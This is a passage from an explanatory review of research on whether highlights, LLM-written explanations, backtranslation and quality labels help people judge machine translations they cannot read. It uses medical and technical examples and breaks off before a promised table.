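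The method first aligns words to produce a list of matching phrases, allowing for words with no counterpart in the other language. The software then deletes one phrase pair at a time, and a separate model scores how similar the rest of the two sentences are. If deleting a pair makes the sentences much more alike, that pair probably contains the difference.

Deleting most of a sentence would often remove the difference too, so the method favours short phrases. When the similarity score after a deletion is zero or higher, the software ranks the phrase pair by

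similarity after deletion × e^(−length of phrase pair ÷ length of both sentences)

Suppose the two sentences have 20 words in total. Deleting a two-word pair gives a similarity of 0.8, and deleting a ten-word pair gives 0.9. Adjusting for length lowers these scores to 0.72 and 0.55, so the software highlights the shorter pair. It then removes that pair and repeats the search until the sentences count as equivalent or no further deletion helps.

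This approach could work better than projection for the medicine instruction. Deleting "Do not" from the English leaves "take this medicine with alcohol", which matches the Spanish. The software could then highlight "Do not" in the source text, even though no Spanish word corresponds to it. That would help a sender much more than a red "Tome" or "take".

Briakou and colleagues tested the highlights on 418 English–French sentence pairs in which people had marked subtle differences in meaning. Against those marks, the highlights had an F1 of 62% in English and 64% in French. LIME and SHAP, two standard techniques for explaining a model's output, scored between 39% and 41%, slightly below random highlighting. Both techniques assess each word separately and do not account for how words in the two languages relate.

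The researchers then tested whether the highlights helped bilingual people. In one study, they altered the English side of some English–French and English–Spanish translations. One change turned "the title of executive producer" into the vaguer "a senior role". They reworded other sentences without changing their meaning, so that participants could not treat every unusual phrasing as an error. Participants judged the sentence pairs more reliably with highlights than without, although the researchers used a significance threshold of 0.1, more lenient than the usual 0.05. In another study, the highlights helped bilinguals detect critical errors in machine translations from Portuguese into English.

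### What professional translators did with highlights

Professional translators are even better placed to use highlights, since correcting translations is their job. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) involved 42 of them, working from English into Italian or Dutch. To compare highlights, 24 of the translators each corrected the same 64 documents, a mix of biomedical abstracts and social media posts. The other 18 prepared materials or assessed the results.

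For each language, three translators worked without highlights and three with each of the following kinds:

- marks from xCOMET-XXL
- marks where the translation system itself had been uncertain, measured by how much its word probabilities varied over ten runs with parts of the network randomly switched off
- marks based on human corrections, "minor" where two of three earlier translators had changed the text and "major" where all three had

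The researchers also planted 13 critical errors, such as added negations and altered numbers, and all three kinds of highlight marked most of them. This is far better than one would expect from the competition scores, but 13 errors is a small sample, and all of them were deliberate.

No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster. Highlights sped up translation into Italian but made little difference for Dutch, and speed depended more on the individual translator than on the type of highlight. The researchers compared each translator's speed with highlights to their speed on a later set of similar documents without them. With highlights, two-thirds were slower on biomedical texts, some taking twice as long, while two-thirds were faster on social media posts, by up to three times. Editing took longer when more of the text was highlighted.

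Even the highlights based on human corrections had only a modest advantage over the automatic ones. Sarti and colleagues conclude that more accurate highlights are not necessarily more useful in professional work. This conclusion does not carry over to senders, for whom accuracy should matter more. A translator reads the whole text anyway, so they can find an unmarked error or dismiss a false alarm. A sender who cannot read the translation can do neither, so any mistake in the highlighting can mislead them.

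The benefit that Briakou and colleagues found may not extend to these senders either, since their participants could read both highlighted phrases. A sender who sees "Do not" highlighted in the English knows which part of the message is in doubt but cannot compare it with the translation. They could still reword that part and translate it again, or ask a bilingual friend about two words instead of a whole page. Neither study tested whether people who know only one language would do this, or whether it would lead them to send fewer dangerous translations.

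## Does a model-written explanation help users judge, or does it only persuade them?

A sender who sees "Do not" highlighted still has to guess what went wrong in the Spanish. A model-written explanation can state the error in English, for instance that the translation tells the patient to take the medicine with alcohol.

There are two ways to produce such explanations. The simpler one is to give a large language model the source text and the translation and ask for a one- or two-sentence assessment, as Ki and colleagues did. The model has to find any errors, judge how serious they are and describe them. The other way is to have a highlighter mark the errors and a language model explain each mark.

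Treviso, Guerreiro and colleagues (2024) took the second route in *xTower*. They trained an open model with 13 billion parameters on GPT-4's explanations of about 63,000 errors that human annotators had marked. xTower receives the source text, the translation with its errors and their severity marked, and an overall rating from "weak" to "best". It explains each error, then gives a corrected translation.

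In one example, the German translation of "All were wearing avalanche beacons" used "Lawinenschilder" for "avalanche beacons". A red highlight would show an English speaker only that this word is suspect. The explanation adds that the word means "avalanche signs", whereas beacons are devices for finding people under snow, and the correction replaces it with "Lawinensuchgeräte".

If the highlighter misses an error, xTower does not explain it. If the highlighter marks a correct word, xTower's explanation is sometimes that nothing is wrong, but it may also describe a nonexistent error or suggest a stylistic change. Expert translators rated, on a scale from 0 to 6, how well the explanations related to the marked errors. The explanations averaged 4.3 to 4.4 when people had marked the errors and 3.4 to 3.5 when the highlighter xCOMET had marked them.

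The translators also rated how well the explanations helped them understand the error, with averages of 4.6 for English–German and 4.4 for Chinese–English. However, they rated only explanations that addressed human-marked errors and had already scored at least 4 for relatedness. In the broader sample, 59% of the explanations were accurate or otherwise useful, 14% explained a genuine error incorrectly, and 27% misidentified the problem or offered boilerplate.

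High helpfulness ratings do not show that explanations improve decisions. The translators could compare each explanation with both texts, which a sender cannot do. People can also find an aid useful when it does not make them more accurate. In one experiment in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), about 100 people per group answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's recommendations. Among those who also saw explanations written by an expert, 63% found the AI useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only a confidence score with the recommendations. The two groups were about equally accurate.

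### How often the model's judgment is right

The direct design depends on the model noticing critical errors. Chopra and colleagues and *How Small Can You Go?* measured this ability on its own by asking models to label English–German translations "error" or "no error" without giving reasons. They used WMT21 and WMT22, which come from the annual machine translation competitions, and SynCED-EnDe, which consists largely of artificial errors that people then checked.

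The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients, on which guessing scores 0 and perfect labels score 1. When errors are rare, always answering "no error" gives a model high accuracy but not a high coefficient. "Trained" means the researchers trained the model further on examples of the task.

| Test set | Pairs (with critical errors) | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini, trained | Gemma 3 1B, trained |
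|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT21 | 1,000 (300) | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| WMT22 | 17,280 (951) | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| SynCED-EnDe | 1,000 (500) | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

GPT-4o was close to perfect on the artificial errors but poor on WMT21, where the changes in meaning are subtler. Training helped a lot on WMT22 but much less on WMT21. Model size also mattered, although Gemma, with only a billion parameters, did slightly better on WMT21 after training than GPT-4o did without it. Gemma can run on a laptop, which would suit a clinic that cannot send patients' texts to an outside server.

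A sender can't tell from a correlation of 0.33 how many critical errors GPT-4o catches or how many of its warnings are false, but the published scores allow a rough estimate of both. By that estimate, GPT-4o caught about two-thirds of the critical errors on WMT21, and slightly more than half of its warnings were false. The researchers then tried a longer prompt that listed types of critical error and told the model to answer "no error" when uncertain. The correlation rose to 0.41, but the share of errors caught fell to just over half. A developer who chose the prompt with the higher correlation would therefore have let more critical errors through. On WMT22, with the original prompt, GPT-4o caught at least 95% of the errors, but about two in three of its warnings were false.

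Different models miss different kinds of error. In *How Small Can You Go?*, the two smallest models, with 350 million and 600 million parameters, mostly missed wrong numbers and names. Models with a billion parameters handled these better but still struggled with subtle reversals of sentiment and rewordings that affected safety.

These are all older or smaller models. Popov and colleagues tested newer ones on English–Russian translations and found that the results depended heavily on the prompt. With standard evaluation prompts, GPT-5.4 found only 45% to 50% of the severe errors that expert linguists had marked. It reached 75% in ORBIT only with a different prompt that included two carefully annotated examples. With that prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 found 72% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 68%. When a sender simply asks a chatbot whether a translation is all right, the question is probably closer to the standard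 prompts than to the one in ORBIT.

Results also vary by language. The version of ORBIT that combines three models found 82% of severe errors in Russian, but 79% from English into Italian, 60% from English into Chinese and 54% from Czech into German. Human annotators also disagree about errors in these languages, so some apparent misses may be errors that another annotator would not have marked. Popov and colleagues also found that models often rated major errors as less serious than the experts did, so an explanation might describe a dangerous error as minor.

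Language models are particularly weak at finding omissions. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared four models with human annotators. For omissions, agreement between two humans had an F1 of only 0.36. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.30 with the humans, and the other three models reached between 0.06 and 0.15. These figures cover all omissions, not only glaring ones such as a lost "not".

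The same study contains a clear case of false reassurance. In the 2025 competition, about 60% of the translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. Human annotators and models were both instructed to give a translation in the wrong variety a score of zero. The annotators did so consistently, but the models gave these translations high scores because the meaning was correct. An explanation from one of these models would presumably have praised the translations.

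Researchers who use language models as judges take precautions that an ordinary translation app may not. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to assess translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. It also gave each model an English reference translation, and counted a translation as wrong only if at least two of the three models judged it wrong.

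### Why a wrong explanation convinces people

Suppose the model misses the error in the medicine instruction and writes, "The translation is accurate. It uses the polite form 'Tome', which suits a medical instruction." The second sentence is correct, and to a sender who knows no Spanish, it looks like evidence that the model has examined the text closely. But the polite form has no bearing on the missing negation, and the sender has no way of knowing that.

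Experiments outside translation show that such explanations can strongly sway people. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, participants judged beer and book reviews and answered the law school questions. For the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's recommended answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Overall, explanations did not improve accuracy significantly more than a confidence score did.

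The exception was the book reviews, where explanations increased accuracy by 5% on the items the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see these mistakes for themselves and learned to rely on the AI less. Senders, by contrast, cannot see mistakes in the translation.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge whether claims that other people had written to be deceptive were true or false. Some participants saw only the claims, some also saw ten Wikipedia passages, and others also saw an explanation by ChatGPT, whose verdicts were right for 78% of the claims. Participants were right 59% of the time with the claims alone, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanations. Those with the passages took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for those with the explanations.

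That average combines two very different results. When the explanation's verdict was right, participants were right 87% of the time, up from 61% without help. When its verdict was wrong, they were right only 35% of the time, down from 49%. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed anything odd. Many said the explanation looked convincing, or that they knew nothing about the subject and trusted ChatGPT. Most people sending a translation they can't read would also have to take the explanation on trust.

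Each group had only 16 people, but a larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| | Theta right: answer only | Theta right: with explanation | Theta wrong: answer only | Theta wrong: with explanation |
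|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who answered correctly | 67.2% | 78.2% | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| Confidence (1–7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 4.92 | 5.47 |
| Rated quality of justification (1–7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 2.81 | 5.51 |
| Would ask a follow-up question | 71.4% | 28.2% | 65.3% | 27.6% |

Accuracy fell only slightly when Theta was wrong, partly because participants already did badly on these questions. The other rows are more worrying for a sender. People rated the justifications for wrong answers as highly as those for right ones, and an explanation made them more confident whether the answer was right or wrong. It also made them much less likely to ask a follow-up question. A sender who has read a fluent but wrong explanation may be less inclined to ask a bilingual friend.

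Three of Theta's explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. This suggests that explanations of translations might help more if they included the literal meaning of the Spanish in English. If an explanation called the Spanish accurate but gave its literal meaning as "take this medicine with alcohol", the sender could spot the contradiction. Kim and colleagues did not test this, and a model that misinterprets the Spanish may also get the literal meaning wrong.

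Explanations seem to do less harm when people can easily check them. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (*Show me the evidence*, 2026) showed 208 people an AI's verdicts on factual claims, along with two pieces of evidence they could open on the same screen. Participants could accept each verdict or decide that the claim needed more research, much as a sender can share a translation or have someone review it. Those who saw no explanation accepted 36% of the wrong verdicts. Those who read an explanation of the verdict accepted 39%, and those who read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty accepted 32%. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

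The explanations made participants less likely to open all the evidence, with 55% to 57% doing so, compared with 83% of those without explanations. Participants could read the evidence in English and often noticed when an explanation didn't match it. A sender who can't read Spanish can't make that check, because the equivalent evidence is the Spanish text.

### How accurate an explainer would have to be

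Explanations can still be worth heeding, because persuading people to follow a model helps them if the model is right often enough. In the study by Si and colleagues, ChatGPT was right 78% of the time and participants 74%, so participants would have done slightly better had they always agreed with it. Ki and colleagues found that explanations significantly improved senders' decisions too.

How often an explainer must be right depends on the alternative. Right explanations increase people's accuracy by some amount, and wrong ones reduce it. The two effects cancel out when the explainer's accuracy is

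break-even accuracy = loss when wrong ÷ (gain when right + loss when wrong)

In the fact-checking experiment, correct explanations raised users' accuracy by 26 points compared with seeing the claims alone, and wrong ones lowered it by 14. At those rates, explanations would improve accuracy on average if more than 35% of them (14 ÷ 40) were correct.

| Experiment | Explanation compared with | Gain when right (points) | Loss when wrong (points) | Break-even accuracy |
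|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Claim alone | 26 | 14 | 35% |
| Si and colleagues | Wikipedia passages | 8 | 19 | 70% |
| Kim and colleagues | Answer alone | 11.0 | 4.6 | 29% |
| Kim and colleagues | Answer with sources | 4.8 | 14.6 | 75% |

Even a mediocre explainer is better than no help, because people without help did about as well as guessing, or worse, on these difficult questions. An explainer has to be right at least 70% to 75% of the time to be more useful than evidence that people can read for themselves. This calculation assumes that people would respond to explanations in the same way however accurate the explainer was, which is doubtful. People would probably trust an explainer less if they kept catching its mistakes, although senders would rarely catch them.

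Break-even accuracy also gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight. For a sender, which is worse depends on how much harm a mistranslation would do and how much trouble it is to have a message checked. Suppose 20 of 1,000 messages contain a critical error, and the explainer flags 80% of these but also wrongly flags 20% of the other 980. A sender who always follows it has 212 messages checked, which catches 16 of the critical errors, and sends the other 4 unchecked.

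Compared with sending everything unchecked, following the explainer takes about 13 checks for each error caught. For casual messages, where a mistake is less trouble than 13 checks, the sender might as well send everything unchecked. Compared with having a bilingual person check all 1,000 messages, following the explainer saves 788 checks but lets 4 errors through, or one for every 197 checks saved. For most everyday messages, that makes following the explainer worthwhile.

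The explainer may not be accurate enough to rely on for a medical instruction. If sending a critical error is as bad as 1,000 unnecessary checks, the explainer would have to catch more than 96% of critical errors for following it to be better than having everything checked. GPT-4o caught about that share of the artificial errors in SynCED-EnDe and of the errors in WMT22, but only about two-thirds of those in WMT21. For severe errors in Russian, the best result that Popov and colleagues report is 84%, from a combination of five models.

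## What does backtranslation reveal, and what does it hide?

A sender who cannot check a model-written explanation against the Spanish can at least compare a backtranslation with their own English. Many people already use backtranslation, which needs no special software. Mehandru and colleagues note that translation apps let users reverse the direction with a single click, and that doctors are among those who do. Backtranslation also supplies half of every question-answer table, so its failures affect those tables too.

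The comparison is hard to interpret because it covers two translations. The forward pass turns the sender's English into Spanish, and the return pass turns the Spanish back into English. Either pass can go wrong, but only the forward pass affects the person who receives the message.

### Four possible outcomes

| Outcome | Original | Translation | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forward error shows | Do not take this medicine with alcohol. | Tome este medicamento con alcohol. | Take this medicine with alcohol. |
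| The return pass hides a forward error | tit for tat | melharuco para o tat | tit for tat |
| The return pass spoils a good translation | Select this link to look at our home page. | Selezioni questo collegamento per guardare il nostro Home Page. | Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page. |
| Both passes are right | The spirit is willing but the flesh is weak. | Дух желает, но плоть слаба. | The spirit wishes, but the flesh is weak. |

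The medicine instruction is the invented example used throughout. Somers (2005) produced the other three in *Round-Trip Translation* with free online tools of the time. The Portuguese version of "tit for tat" is nonsense. The tool apparently translated "tit" as the bird and left "tat" unchanged, then reversed both steps when translating back. The Italian is fine, apart perhaps from the gender of one word, but the backtranslation mistranslated the polite command "Selezioni" as the noun "selections".

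A sender sees only the original and the backtranslation. Judging by those, they would send the nonsense Portuguese and hold back the good Italian.

Even when both passes are right, the two English texts seldom match word for word. Somers points out that two human translators would not manage that either. The sender therefore has to decide which differences matter, which can be hard. In the hospital study, a sentence telling a patient that "you had a loss of consciousness after getting an IV placed" came back from Chinese as "You are in the hospital because you lose consciousness after the vein injection." Chinese verbs have no tense, so the return pass had to supply one, and the present tense looks like an error. A doctor who doesn't know this may wonder whether the Chinese describes one fainting episode or a recurring problem.

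### Does a good round trip predict a good translation?

Researchers in machine translation had long dismissed "round-trip translation" as a test of quality, but Somers knew of no published evidence for or against it. He used five online tools to translate four texts of about 100 sentences each, then translate the results back into the original language. He scored the translations and backtranslations with BLEU, an automatic measure that counts the words and short phrases a text shares with a reference text.

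On one automatic measure, the scores of translations and their backtranslations had effectively no correlation (−0.04), so a good backtranslation did not indicate a good translation. A second automatic measure gave a correlation of 0.61, which Somers still considered too low to be useful. Backtranslations often scored higher than the translations they came from, and the gap was widest for the worst translations.

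Much of this is due to how the tools worked. When they could not analyse a sentence, they translated it word by word. Translating the result back the same way restores most of the original words, though in a jumbled order, and BLEU rewards matching words. One backtranslation that began "Everyone of which here delighted become us" still earned a respectable score, though a human reader would have rejected it at once. Somers acknowledged this weakness and wanted to repeat the test with human ratings.

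In *The Efficacy of Round-trip Translation for MT Evaluation*, Aiken and Park (2010) ran ten English passages through Google Translate into Korean and back, and a native English speaker rated how understandable the results were. These ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with ratings of a one-way translation of the same passages. The correlation doesn't show that backtranslation reveals errors in the machine's Korean, because the one-way translation started from a person's Korean version and went into English, so it tested the return direction. Nobody rated the machine's Korean, which is the only part a Korean reader would see.

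Both studies also averaged over whole texts. A sender needs to know whether one particular error will show.

### Do better models hide more errors?

The tools Somers used hid errors by copying words back, while a modern system can hide them by producing what the writer probably meant. If a warning not to take a medicine with alcohol is mistranslated as advice to take it with alcohol, a model trained on many medical leaflets may turn that advice back into the usual warning.

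In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) measured this effect in operator manuals for farm machinery. The test used 5,332 passages in 24 languages, each with one planted error, such as a wrong number or a missing negation. EuroLLM-1.7B, a small open language model, translated the passages back into English, and software checked whether each error was still visible. Oksanen then trained the model on other manuals from the same manufacturer and repeated the test.

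| Planted error | Visible before training | Visible after training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed unit | 100% | 88% |
| Changed number | 97% | 93% |
| "Must" weakened to "should" or "may" | 94% | 30% |
| Missing negation | 85% | 66% |
| Opposite word, such as "on" for "off" | 70% | 60% |

Training brought the model's backtranslations closer to the English manuals and raised a standard quality score from 80.0 to 84.9. But the model also learned what manuals normally say, so it often restored the original wording where the translation had weakened it. In one Estonian passage, Oksanen had weakened an instruction to say that used oil "should" be collected. The trained model translated this back as "Used oil must be collected and sent to a disposal company." The share of weakened obligations that came back with their original wording rose from 3% to 62% after training. Oksanen also compared some texts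 by eye and saw the weakened obligation in all nine backtranslations from the untrained model but in none of nine from the trained one.

A hospital that trains a translation system on its own leaflets would therefore do better to use a general system for the return pass.

The untrained model is closer to what most senders would use, and most errors remained visible in its backtranslations. But the software also found a discrepancy in a number, unit, obligation, negation or opposite word in 24% of its backtranslations of unaltered text. Some may have been real differences between the manuals, but many probably came from the backtranslation itself or from ordinary variation in wording.

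Suppose that 20 of 1,000 messages have lost a negation. At the untrained model's rates, backtranslation would reveal 17 of these errors and show suspicious differences in about 235 of the 980 good messages. A sender who had every suspicious message checked would need about 252 checks to catch 17 errors, and would miss 3. With the imaginary explainer in the previous section, the sender needed 212 checks to catch 16, so the two aids would perform about equally well. This assumes that the sender notices every visible difference, which Oksanen did not test with readers.

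Oksanen also trained the same small model to compare the English with the translation directly and report any difference. It found 90% of the planted errors, not counting missing conditions such as "after cleaning". But on real Finnish translations, 19 of the 20 alerts Oksanen checked were false.

There is some evidence that stronger models repair fewer flaws in the text they translate. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, sent English texts through chains of four languages and back. The texts included 60 sentences made deliberately difficult with idioms, ambiguous words and confusing grammar. When an intermediate translation was awkward or too literal, the stronger models often kept the awkwardness because they were told to translate faithfully.

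This is encouraging, but it comes from reading examples, without counting how often it happened. It also concerns clumsy phrasing, and a model that preserves a clumsy idiom may still restore a missing "not" when the sentence is implausible without it. Skorobogat and colleagues accept that a correct round trip does not guarantee correct translations in between. Instructions are not a reliable safeguard either. Oksanen instructed the model not to correct or improve the content, but after training it did so anyway.

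Language models may also return the original because they have memorised the passage or recognise that the task is a round trip. *The Paradox of Poetic Intent in Back-Translation* (2025) describes cases of "verbatim back-translation", in which a model reproduces the source text exactly. If a sender asks a chatbot to translate a message and then translate it back in the same conversation, the model can copy the original from earlier in the conversation. Using a new conversation or a different system at least removes that source of false agreement.

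The translation back is less reliable for less widely used languages. Skorobogat and colleagues tested models on chains of four languages. The best model produced an acceptable final text 97% of the time when the chain contained only well-resourced languages, but 59% of the time when it included languages such as Amharic or Quechua. A single round trip would do better, but a sender whose message comes back from Somali as gibberish still can't tell whether the Somali is gibberish too.

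Software can use backtranslation to decide which translations a person should review first. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* tested this on 3,000 English translations from Pali, selected to include many bad ones, by comparing each backtranslation with the Pali original. Reviewing the 20% of translations whose backtranslations matched worst would have caught 67% of the major errors. A score that skipped the backtranslation step would have caught 71%, mostly the same errors, so backtranslation added little even for automatic sorting.

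### Rewriting a message until it comes back right

A sender who sees a problem in the backtranslation can reword the message and try again. In the pilot study by Zouhar and Bojar, eight Czech speakers with little or no German wrote German questions and descriptions of technical problems this way. Most checked the backtranslation. If it looked wrong, they tried synonyms, and if that failed, they simplified the sentence, sometimes until it was ungrammatical.

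Someone with excellent German graded the translations from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The average grade improved from 3.85 for the first complete versions to 2.77 for the final ones. Yet 24% of the final translations received the worst grade, even though the participants had accepted them. Zouhar and Bojar assume that the tool misled users in these cases. The pilot had no comparison group without backtranslation, and some early versions may have contained typos that people would have corrected anyway.

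The larger experiment in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* allowed a proper comparison. The 52 participants, nearly all native English speakers, saw screenshots of web forms that contained a request, for example to a hotel. They wrote the request in English, and a machine translated it into Czech or Estonian as they typed. For each request, the tool randomly showed some, all or none of three aids:

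- a backtranslation
- red highlights on English words that the system had probably translated badly
- suggested paraphrases of the English

Participants could revise their English as often as they liked, then rated their confidence in the translation from 1 to 5. Native speakers of Czech and Estonian later rated the translation's quality on the same scale. The analysis covered 2,486 messages.

Backtranslation raised participants' confidence by about 0.6 points without a significant gain in quality. With backtranslation alone, confidence averaged 4.15 and quality 4.24. With highlights alone, quality was nearly the same, at 4.13, but confidence averaged only 2.84. Across all the messages, the correlation between confidence and quality was just 0.14, so a participant's confidence said little about how good the message was.

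The other aids did no better. Paraphrases increased confidence while quality stayed the same or fell slightly. The highlights came from a model that was poor at finding mistranslated words, and participants did not find them useful. People were also equally confident in two Czech systems even though one produced slightly worse translations, possibly because that system was faster.

Zouhar and colleagues give three examples of what happened when participants reworded a message:

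| First wording | Problem in the Czech | New wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I teach my son English" | "English" became the word for an Englishman | "English language" | Correct |
| "make a payment by mobile" | The payment was for a mobile phone | "from my mobile" | Correct |
| "if my ID has expired" | None | "out of date" | Ungrammatical, with a verb meaning "became obsolete" |

A faithful backtranslation would expose the first two problems, since a parent would notice a reference to "my son the Englishman". It might not expose the third, because it could easily turn the Czech verb back into "out of date".

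People who reworded their messages also partly solved the translation problem by saying something slightly different, which helps to explain why quality hardly improved. When participants had only the backtranslation and revised a complete message, the final translation matched their English 0.33 points better than the earlier one had, but the revised English matched the original request 0.24 points less well. Overall, the translation came only 0.10 points closer to the request, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The raters may have been strict, though, and counted some harmless rewording as a change of meaning.

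The average quality was already 4.19 out of 5, which also left little room for improvement. The pilot used a weaker translation system on harder tasks, which may be why rewriting appeared to help more there.

Repeated rewriting can also make a sender more likely to send a bad translation, because each new attempt is another chance for the backtranslation to hide an error. Suppose that half of all possible wordings of a difficult sentence lead to a bad translation, and that backtranslation makes 15% of the bad translations look right and a quarter of the good ones look wrong. A sender who tries once, and asks for help if the backtranslation looks wrong, sends a bad translation 7.5% of the time, compared with about 17% for a sender who keeps rewriting until it looks right. For an important message, it may be safer to ask for help after one or two failed attempts.

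### Doctors with backtranslations or quality labels

In the study by Mehandru and colleagues, 65 doctors who knew no Chinese judged 28 sentences from six emergency-department discharge instructions, which Google Translate had translated into Chinese. They had to decide whether to give each translation to a patient, and could not rewrite anything. They were told to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient, and to ignore legal concerns.

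Each doctor first judged all the sentences without help, then again with one of two aids. Thirty-five saw a backtranslation by Google Translate, and the other 30 saw a quality label.

The labels came from COMET-QE, a quality estimation model that gives each translation a score between −1 and 1. The researchers divided the scores into three ranges, using a bilingual doctor's judgments of 125 other sentences to set the cutoffs. The table compares the labels with the bilingual physicians' assessments of the 28 translations.

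| Meaning of the label | Adequate translations | Inadequate translations | Translations with moderate or greater risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the source | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Most of the meaning retained | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Only some of the meaning preserved | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The labels helped more than backtranslation on the main measure, confidence-weighted accuracy, which is scored here from −100 to 100. Scores rose from 11.2 without help to 19.6 with the labels. With backtranslation they went from 7.9 to 8.6, which is no real change.

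For the dangerous translations, the result was the reverse. These are the shares of doctors who made the right decision on six of the nine:

| Subject of the sentence | Risk | With backtranslation | With a quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| No alcohol or driving with a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
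| Draining of a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Drugs for epilepsy | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |

COMET-QE missed two of the nine risky translations entirely, rating them as consistent with the source. The middle label, for translations that retain most of the meaning, probably did more harm. It covered five of the nine, including both high-risk sentences. A doctor who sees that label may reasonably consider the translation good enough, and cannot tell whether the missing part is the dose of an antibiotic. Doctors who handed out only the translations labelled "consistent" would have held back seven of the nine risky ones and made the right decision on 19 of the 28 sentences.

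A backtranslation can show the actual errors in a translation. The Chinese version of the epilepsy sentence gave the diagnosis as something like "seizure of seizure" and garbled a drug name. If similar errors appear in the English backtranslation, a doctor can see that the translation is unusable.

The two results are compatible because the main measure counts all mistakes equally. Doctors with labels did better on the adequate translations, and doctors with backtranslations did better on the inadequate ones. A backtranslation exposes errors, but it also makes good translations look clumsy, as in "lose[s] consciousness after the vein injection". Doctors who see many clumsy backtranslations will hold back more translations, including some that were fine.

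An invented example with the study's mix of 15 adequate and 13 inadequate translations shows how this works:

| | Bad translations held back | Good translations given out | Right decisions | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious group | 11 of 13 | 5 of 15 | 16 of 28 | 2 | 10 |
| Trusting group | 6 of 13 | 13 of 15 | 19 of 28 | 7 | 2 |

The trusting group is more accurate, but it misses five more errors, while the cautious group raises eight more false alarms. The cautious group does better if a missed error is more than 1.6 times as harmful as a false alarm (8 ÷ 5). For most medical instructions, the ratio is surely much higher.

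Doctors who used backtranslation may have caught some errors by being cautious, since a doctor who refuses every translation also catches every error. But they were not just refusing everything, because their average score on the main measure was above zero. More than half of the translations were adequate, so a doctor who refused them all with equal confidence would have scored below zero.

The study was also limited to 28 sentences in one language pair, and the researchers chose them partly because they were complex or contained ambiguous words. No group judged the sentences twice without an aid, so some of the improvement with labels could have come from a second look. But the difference between the two groups on the harmful sentences is too large for a second look to explain.

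When asked afterwards how confident they would be using their system in clinical work, the doctors who had seen backtranslations averaged 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for those who had seen labels. In the shopping experiment, backtranslation had increased confidence. The shoppers were asked a different question, but their messages were also mostly translated well, and they could revise any that came back wrong. The doctors saw fixed medical sentences, almost half of them translated inadequately. Backtranslation seems to reassure people when the text comes back without visible errors, which is misleading when translating it back has hidden an error.

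Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining quality estimation with backtranslation. A quality estimation model evaluates the translation directly, so it might catch an error that disappears in the backtranslation, while a backtranslation might expose one that the model misses. Giving out a translation only when both aids looked good would catch more errors than either aid alone, but it would also raise more false alarms. The researchers did not test how doctors would respond when the two disagreed.

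## How do question-answer checks find errors?

A doctor who compares a discharge instruction with a clumsy backtranslation has to decide which of many small differences matter. A question-answer check splits that comparison into questions about one detail at a time.

The method comes from reading comprehension tests. In 1993, Masaru Tomita and colleagues evaluated translation systems with TOEFL, an English exam. People had to write the questions and check the answers in such tests. According to *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), this effort led most researchers to prefer simpler quality ratings.

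*Just Ask! Evaluating Machine Translation by Asking and Answering Questions* (Krubiński, Ghadery and colleagues, 2021) describes a system called MTEQA that automates the process. It picks out key phrases in a human reference translation, writes a question about each, and answers the questions from the machine translation. MTEQA was good at comparing whole translation systems, but a sender needs a judgment on a single message. *MTEQA at WMT21 Metrics Shared Task* (2021), by the same researchers, reports that for individual English–German sentences, an improved version had a correlation of 0.16 with human rankings, compared with 0.30 for a simple measure of matching words and phrases.

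### From a sentence to a score

MTEQA needs a reference translation, which a sender does not have. *AskQE* needs only the source text and the machine translation. It works in five steps:

1. GPT-4o breaks the source text into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. A small language model labels each fact according to whether the source entails it, meaning that the fact follows from the text. The software discards facts that fail this test.
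3. Llama 3 70B, an open language model, receives the source and the remaining facts and writes questions.
4. The same model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from a backtranslation by Google Translate.
5. The software measures how similar the two answers are.

For "Do not take this medicine with alcohol", GPT-4o might produce the facts "You should not take this medicine with alcohol" and "Alcohol stops this medicine from working". The filter should remove the second because the instruction doesn't state it, even though it may be true. In the tests, GPT-4o produced an average of 3.6 facts per sentence, the filter kept 3.1, and Llama wrote 3.4 questions. These steps took about six seconds per sentence on eight graphics processors.

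The table shows how two invented questions would handle two different mistranslations of the medicine instruction.

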